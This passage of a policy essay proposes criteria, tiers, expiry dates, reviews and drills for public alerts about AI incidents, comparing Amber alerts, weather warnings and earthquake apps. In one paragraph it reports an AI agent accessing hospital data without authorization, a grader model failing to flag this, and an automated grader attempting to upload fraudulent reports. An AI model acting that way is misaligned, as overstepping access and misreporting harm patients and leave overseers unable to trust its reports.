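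Some of this caution was sensible, because announcing an open vulnerability invites other people to exploit it. But most of the delay seems to have come more from an email going to the wrong place than from secrecy, even though the agency already had a cybersecurity center that operated around the clock. Secrecy would probably matter more in an incident involving weapons or intelligence, where the officials who know the most may be forbidden to tell the people who send alerts.

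Officials might withhold an alert because they fear a market reaction. An alert that named a bank or a listed AI company could cause large losses before anyone confirmed the facts, and the officials responsible would expect angry calls. This fear is poorly documented, and no public record from 2026 seems to show anyone withholding a warning because of it, but the criteria could still address it in advance. Officials should consider a panic that would hurt the public, such as a bank run, but not a company's share price.

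### Where the Amber comparison fails

| | Amber alert | AI alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who tends to have the first evidence | The family or a witness | The developer, or the organization under attack |
| What they usually want | An immediate alert | Often, time to investigate in private |
| When the facts become clear | Usually within hours or days | Possibly months later |
| How often officials decide | Hundreds of times a year nationally | Rarely |

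A parent whose child is missing will call the police, supply a photograph and keep calling. Few AI incidents would have anyone like that at the start. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills intensive-care patients in several hospitals, one of which blames a power outage and another a bad firmware update. No alert is sent because nobody knows there is anything to warn people about, not because someone refuses to send one.

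The Amber record therefore overstates the risk that an AI alert's threshold will loosen. For now, late or missing alerts seem the greater danger. That could change quickly after the first AI incident that kills people whose names the public knows, because their families could campaign as Rowan Morey's mother did. Safeguards have to work against pressure in both directions, and each safeguard has drawbacks.

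### Separating the issuing authority from interested parties

State Amber coordinators find it easier to refuse a request for an alert when they don't have to face the missing child's family. The people who decide whether to issue an AI alert need the same distance from anyone requesting one, and also from the developers, who may want to prevent it.

Staying independent of developers requires evidence that they do not control. Even a well-meaning developer may have unreliable evidence. In the hospital data case, OpenAI used a second AI model to grade the first one's work, and the grader did not consistently flag the unauthorized access. In another incident on October 6, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. A water sample that an engineer tests by hand is better evidence than a developer's assurance that its agent is behaving as it should. If attackers run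 a freely downloadable model on their own computers, the developer may see nothing. This is one reason Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone involved in deploying a system.

Making the issuing authority independent means giving up some technical expertise. The Future Society notes that governments' AI safety institutes have much of the technical knowledge that regulators often lack, but not the regulators' enforcement powers. The institutes also depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, which they might lose if they started sending public alerts. An issuing authority could borrow the institutes' engineers as advisers and still decide for itself whether to send an alert.

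It also adds delay, because each additional office has to read, check and forward the report. Australia's nine days show how long that delay can be. An issuing authority should have one telephone number where utilities, hospitals and developers can reach someone at any hour, and one duty officer who can decide without asking a minister.

### Dividing the rules between statute and agency policy

A statute is harder to change than an agency's policy, as Michigan's Amber criteria showed. This protects good criteria from sudden pressure but also makes mistakes harder to fix. Outdated definitions would be a bigger problem for AI alerts than for Amber alerts, because AI changes much faster than the ways people abduct children.

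A sensible division puts the procedure in the statute and the details in agency rules. The statute would name the issuing authority, require an event to meet every criterion, make the authority publish its reasons, and set a waiting period for changes. The agency would define terms such as "essential service," set figures for casualties, and add examples as new kinds of incident appear.

An agency could still lower the threshold without changing the statute, by defining its terms loosely. For example, it could decide that an hour's interruption to a popular chatbot is the loss of an essential service. The next legislature could also replace the statute after a disaster, though it would have to change the criteria openly.

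### Written reasons for alerts and refusals

Indiana refused to issue an alert for King Walker in a single line, without saying which criterion his case failed to meet. A better record would list each criterion, whether the case met it, the evidence for that, and the time of the decision. A reviewer could then see whether the officer had misread the rules or had read them correctly and been unlucky.

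A duty officer can mark five criteria on a form in a minute and write the full explanation within a few days. The more serious drawback of these records is that a written refusal to issue an alert becomes evidence against the officer if people die, while few people will look for the record of a needless alert. An authority that reviewed only refusals would teach its staff to approve alerts too readily, so it has to review approvals and refusals with equal care.

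Publication can help attackers if the reasons describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. The authority could give the full record to an independent reviewer immediately and publish it later, by a fixed deadline. Without a deadline, publication depends on someone asking for it. The Australian government released its emails and texts about the Medicare breach only after Senator Fatima Payman requested them.

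### A lower tier

When the National Weather Service extended phone alerts to thunderstorms in August 2021, it kept less severe storms in lower tiers that did not trigger them. An official quoted in The Gazette called adding severe thunderstorm warnings "kind of a no-brainer," but the agency added only those for the worst storms. The National Weather Service (2021) divided the warnings into three categories of expected damage, and a storm enters a category if it reaches either the wind speed or the hail size set for it.

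| Category | Wind | Hail diameter | Automatic phone alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 58 mph | 1 inch | No |
| Considerable | 70 mph | 1.75 inches | No |
| Destructive | 80 mph | 2.75 inches | Yes |

On average, about 10 percent of severe thunderstorms reach the top category. Warnings for the others still go out by radio, television and the internet. The agency also compared the new trigger with past disasters. Severe thunderstorms accounted for 13 of the 22 costliest American weather disasters of 2020, and the trigger would have set off phone alerts for many of them, including an August windstorm that caused $11 billion in damage in Iowa.

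This is a useful precedent because the agency widened its phone alerts without sending them for every storm that met its ordinary definition of severe. Numbers also leave less room for argument than a phrase like "enough descriptive information." But forecasters have to estimate the wind before it arrives, and one who feels uneasy about a 75-mph storm could round up. Comparing forecasts with measured winds would reveal that habit. Few AI incidents have anything as easy to measure as wind, although the concentration of a chemical in drinking water comes close.

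Lower tiers have two drawbacks. Fewer people notice them. A 75-mph wind can drop a tree on a house, and a family asleep upstairs won't hear the warning on the radio. Officials may also use a lower tier too freely because it seems harmless.

North Carolina has had the second problem. Besides Amber alerts, the state issues Missing Endangered Alerts for missing people who police believe have dementia or another cognitive impairment. According to the North Carolina Center for Missing Persons' *Statistical Information and Reporting*, the state issued 288 of these alerts in 2025, compared with 14 Amber alerts. Only 58 led to the person being found. Most of the missing people turned up within a day without the alert's help, and the center asks, "Are we activating too fast?" It also asks whether the agencies requesting alerts are meeting the criteria, and whether police could have handled some cases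 at a lower level.

The success rate of 20 percent (58 out of 288) does not settle the matter. It is not far below the 26 percent of Amber alerts that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children credited with a recovery in 2023. An officer looking for a confused man on a cold night cannot wait to see whether he comes home, and 11 of the people in the North Carolina alerts were found dead.

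The criteria are more likely to be the problem. As the center states them, someone must have reported the person missing, and police must believe the person has dementia or a cognitive impairment. The criteria don't require a specific danger or a description that would help the public. The center's records may also be too incomplete for it to answer its own question, since its breakdown of where people went missing from covers only 179 of the 288 alerts. A lower tier for AI incidents would need its own criteria, including that the alert give the public a specific instruction. It would also need the same written reasons and reviews as the full alert.

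### Expiry dates

In 2002 the United States introduced a terrorism warning with no end date, a five-color scale that ran from green for low to red for severe. The country was always at some level, and the colors came with little explanation. "Once you elevate, it's difficult to de-escalate," Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson said in VOA's *US Updates Terror Alert System* (2015). An official who lowers the level the day before an attack will be blamed, but probably no one will complain if it stays high for another month.

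In 2011 the government replaced the colors with individual alerts. An "elevated" alert warned of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warned of one that was also specific and about to happen. In its *National Terrorism Advisory System Public Guide* (2011), the Department of Homeland Security promised that there would be no constant alert and that each alert would expire automatically on a stated date. The secretary could extend an alert if new information arrived or the threat changed. Keeping an alert in place therefore required a decision, which it had not under the color scale.

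By December 2015 the department had not issued any alerts. Johnson said officials had considered one earlier that year but had too little specific information to meet the threshold, according to CBS News' *US Adds 'Bulletin' Category To Terror Alert System* (2015). The admission was useful because it showed that someone was applying the criteria. But Johnson did not describe the threat, so outsiders could not judge whether officials were right not to issue an alert.

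After attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, California, officials wanted to warn the public about a general danger that did not meet the criteria. Rather than stretch the definition of "elevated," they created a lower tier, the Bulletin, which the Department of Homeland Security's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* describes as a notice about broader trends. Johnson issued the first one the same day and said there was no credible, specific threat.

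The Bulletin protected the threshold for alerts, but it brought back part of the old problem. It lasted six months, and officials used it to ask people to report suspicious behavior without naming a place or date to watch. If officials renewed such notices every six months, the public would again have a constant warning. The same could easily happen with an AI version, because there will always be some general trend in AI-assisted attacks to mention.

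An AI alert should expire within hours unless the authority records fresh evidence for renewing it. An alert could then lapse while the danger continues, so the system should remind the duty officer well before the deadline. Legislators could also put an expiry date on changes to the criteria. For example, a looser rule adopted after a disaster might lapse after two years unless the authority showed what the rule had achieved. Such a clause would be easy to write into a law, but a vote to let a law named after a murdered child expire would be very hard to win, so the clause is probably better suited to agency rules.

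### Reviewing a case before changing the criteria

On July 4 and 5, 2019, earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, California, about 125 miles north of Los Angeles. The city's earthquake warning app, ShakeAlertLA, sent no warning for either. It was set to send one only if a quake was at least magnitude 5 and the forecast for Los Angeles County was at least "light" shaking, which is enough to rattle dishes. The forecast was for "weak" shaking. The seismologist Lucy Jones told KQED that the designers had set the public threshold higher than the one in her laboratory because they were worried about false alarms.

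Many residents were upset. After the first quake, the city promised to lower the threshold, CBS News reported in *"We Hear You"*. On August 14, Mayor Eric Garcetti announced the new threshold: the app would send a warning for quakes of magnitude 4.5 or more when weak shaking was forecast. Thomas Heaton, a seismologist at Caltech, said users might get five times as many warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 quakes in 2 days, no warning from ShakeAlertLA* (2019). The City of Los Angeles (2019) listed the change among updates to its app, alongside a do-not-disturb setting.

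The quakes did almost no significant damage in Los Angeles, so the app had not missed an emergency there, and no victim's family was campaigning for a change. Disappointment alone led to new criteria in about six weeks.

The new threshold had good arguments behind it. Dropping to the floor takes seconds, everyone with the app had chosen to install it, and people who feel the shaking know the warning was real. Richard Allen, who directs the Berkeley Seismology Lab, said people wanted warnings of every earthquake they would feel. But Doug Given, who coordinated the federal earthquake warning program, feared that users would become desensitized and fail to protect themselves in a serious quake. Most of the arguments for the change would not apply to an AI alert, which would reach people who had not asked for it and who often could not see the danger for themselves.

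The city also lowered its threshold before anyone had published a full account of what went wrong, and before it had worked out whether the forecast or the threshold was at fault. Light shaking reached much of Los Angeles, so an accurate forecast would have met the old criteria. Chung (2020), in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Performance During the 2019 Ridgecrest Earthquake Sequence*, later traced the system's underestimate of the larger quake to software and hardware faults. Fixing those faults might have produced a warning for the next such quake without a lower threshold. But the same study found that a much lower threshold could have given timely warnings to a large share of the affected sites, so the city may have been right to lower it.

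A review after each case should distinguish faults in the criteria from other failures. If an AI alert fails to go out, the developer may have reported late, the duty officer may have misapplied the criteria, or the criteria may have excluded an event that deserved an alert. Only the last is a reason to rewrite the criteria. Reviewers should first judge the decision on the evidence available at the time, before they learn the outcome, or they will tend to condemn every refusal that ended badly. Reviews take staff away from other work, but a rarely used alert would require few of them.

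A waiting period gives the review time to finish. The National Weather Service announced its thunderstorm categories in *Public Information Statement 21-28* (2021), dated May 3. It invited comments on the wording of the phone messages until June 2, and the change took effect on August 2. The service did not invite comments on the wind speeds, so this was not a full public debate about the threshold. The example does show that an agency can leave three months between proposing a new phone alert and sending the first one.

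Three months would suit an AI alert too, with public comment on the criteria themselves. But a second emergency of the same kind could happen during the wait. An authority that finds a plain defect, such as a definition that leaves out hospitals, should therefore be able to make a temporary correction at once. After 90 days, the old wording would return unless the authority had completed the normal process.

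### Why a count of alerts will not reveal drift

Suppose an auditor checks 20 AI alerts and finds that two did not meet the criteria. The observed rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 1 percent to 32 percent. The auditor therefore cannot tell from this sample whether the authority is excellent or ignores its criteria in almost a third of cases.

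| Alerts checked | Off-criteria | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 84% |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 1 to 32% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 6 to 15% |

Detecting a change is even harder. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing that the rate had doubled from 10 to 20 percent, an auditor would need about 200 alerts from before the change and 200 from after it. Texas issued 54 Amber alerts in 2024, and at that pace it would take about four years to issue each set of 200. An authority that sent two AI alerts a year would take 100 years per set.

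An auditor has even less evidence when an authority sends no alerts. The terrorism system's record of no alerts in more than four years could mean that no threat deserved one, that the threshold was too high, or that officials were too nervous to use it. Reviewing refusals would help distinguish these explanations, because there will be far more refusals than alerts. But if a reviewer checks a random sample of 100 refusals and finds none wrong, about 3 percent of all refusals could still be wrong. The reviewer would do better to read every case that failed on only one criterion, because a slightly different reading of that criterion would have changed the decision.

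Drills can show how officers apply the threshold when there are few real incidents to decide on. The Future Society observes that many organizations have never tested their response plans, whereas aviation and nuclear safety require regular exercises. It recommends drills based on realistic scenarios, and emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds. To measure drift, an authority could give its duty officers the same dozen case files every year, including several close to the threshold, and mix in new files so that the old ones are harder to recognize. If eight officers in ten refuse an alert for a file one year and only three in ten refuse it two years later, the threshold has moved, even if the authority has not sent an alert in the meantime.

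Drills take a few days of staff time each year, plus the work of writing believable files. They also leave out the fear of blame, so an officer who calmly refuses an alert in an exercise might still send one when a mayor is on the phone. Organizers could have one person play the mayor and another play a developer's lawyer who insists the company needs another day.
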